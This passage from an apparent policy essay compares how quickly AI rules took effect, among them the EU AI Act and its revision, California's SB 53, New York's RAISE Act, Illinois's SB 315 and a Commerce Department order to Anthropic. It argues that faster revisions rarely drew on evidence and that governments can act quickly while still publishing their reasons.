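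The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez competes with them, but the worry is reasonable. The Council on Foreign Relations piece compares companies that pay for their own evaluation with the issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what counts as safe.

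### The lags side by side

| Rule | Time to decision | From decision to legal force | Experience available |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal | 38 months | 8 months for the first bans, 42 to 50 for high-risk duties | Little, since few AI laws existed |
| EU revision, from proposal | 8 months | 19 days, with the new bans after 5 months | Late preparations, the staff training duty and the Grok scandal |
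| California's SB 53, from introduction | 9 months | 3 months | A vetoed bill and an expert report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from introduction | 9 months | 12 months | California's text |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the signing of SB 53 | 9 to 10 months | 5 to 6 months, with audits from 2028 | California's text and about six months of practice |
| Order to Anthropic, from the models' release | 3 days | The same day | One report and an unpublished evaluation |
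| White House Accord | Not binding | Not binding | Existing company frameworks |

Much of the difference in speed comes from how many people had to agree. One department needed three days and a state legislature about nine months. The EU needed more than three years to write its law and eight months to revise it. The revision was a smaller task, but its speed suggests that creating a shared law takes much longer than changing one.

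The number of decision makers does not explain the quality of the changes. A revision is better if it responds to evidence about the old rule's effects, and few of these did. The state laws spread before California had results to share, and the EU postponed duties it had never applied. The Commerce Department had evidence of a specific weakness, and Anthropic fixed it, but only one company learned from it.

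A government can, at least in principle, act fast and still publish its reasons. The department could have sent its letter on 12 June and published its evaluation a week later, leaving out the details that would help an attacker. Other developers could then have tested their own models for the same weakness, and other governments could have checked whether the order made sense.
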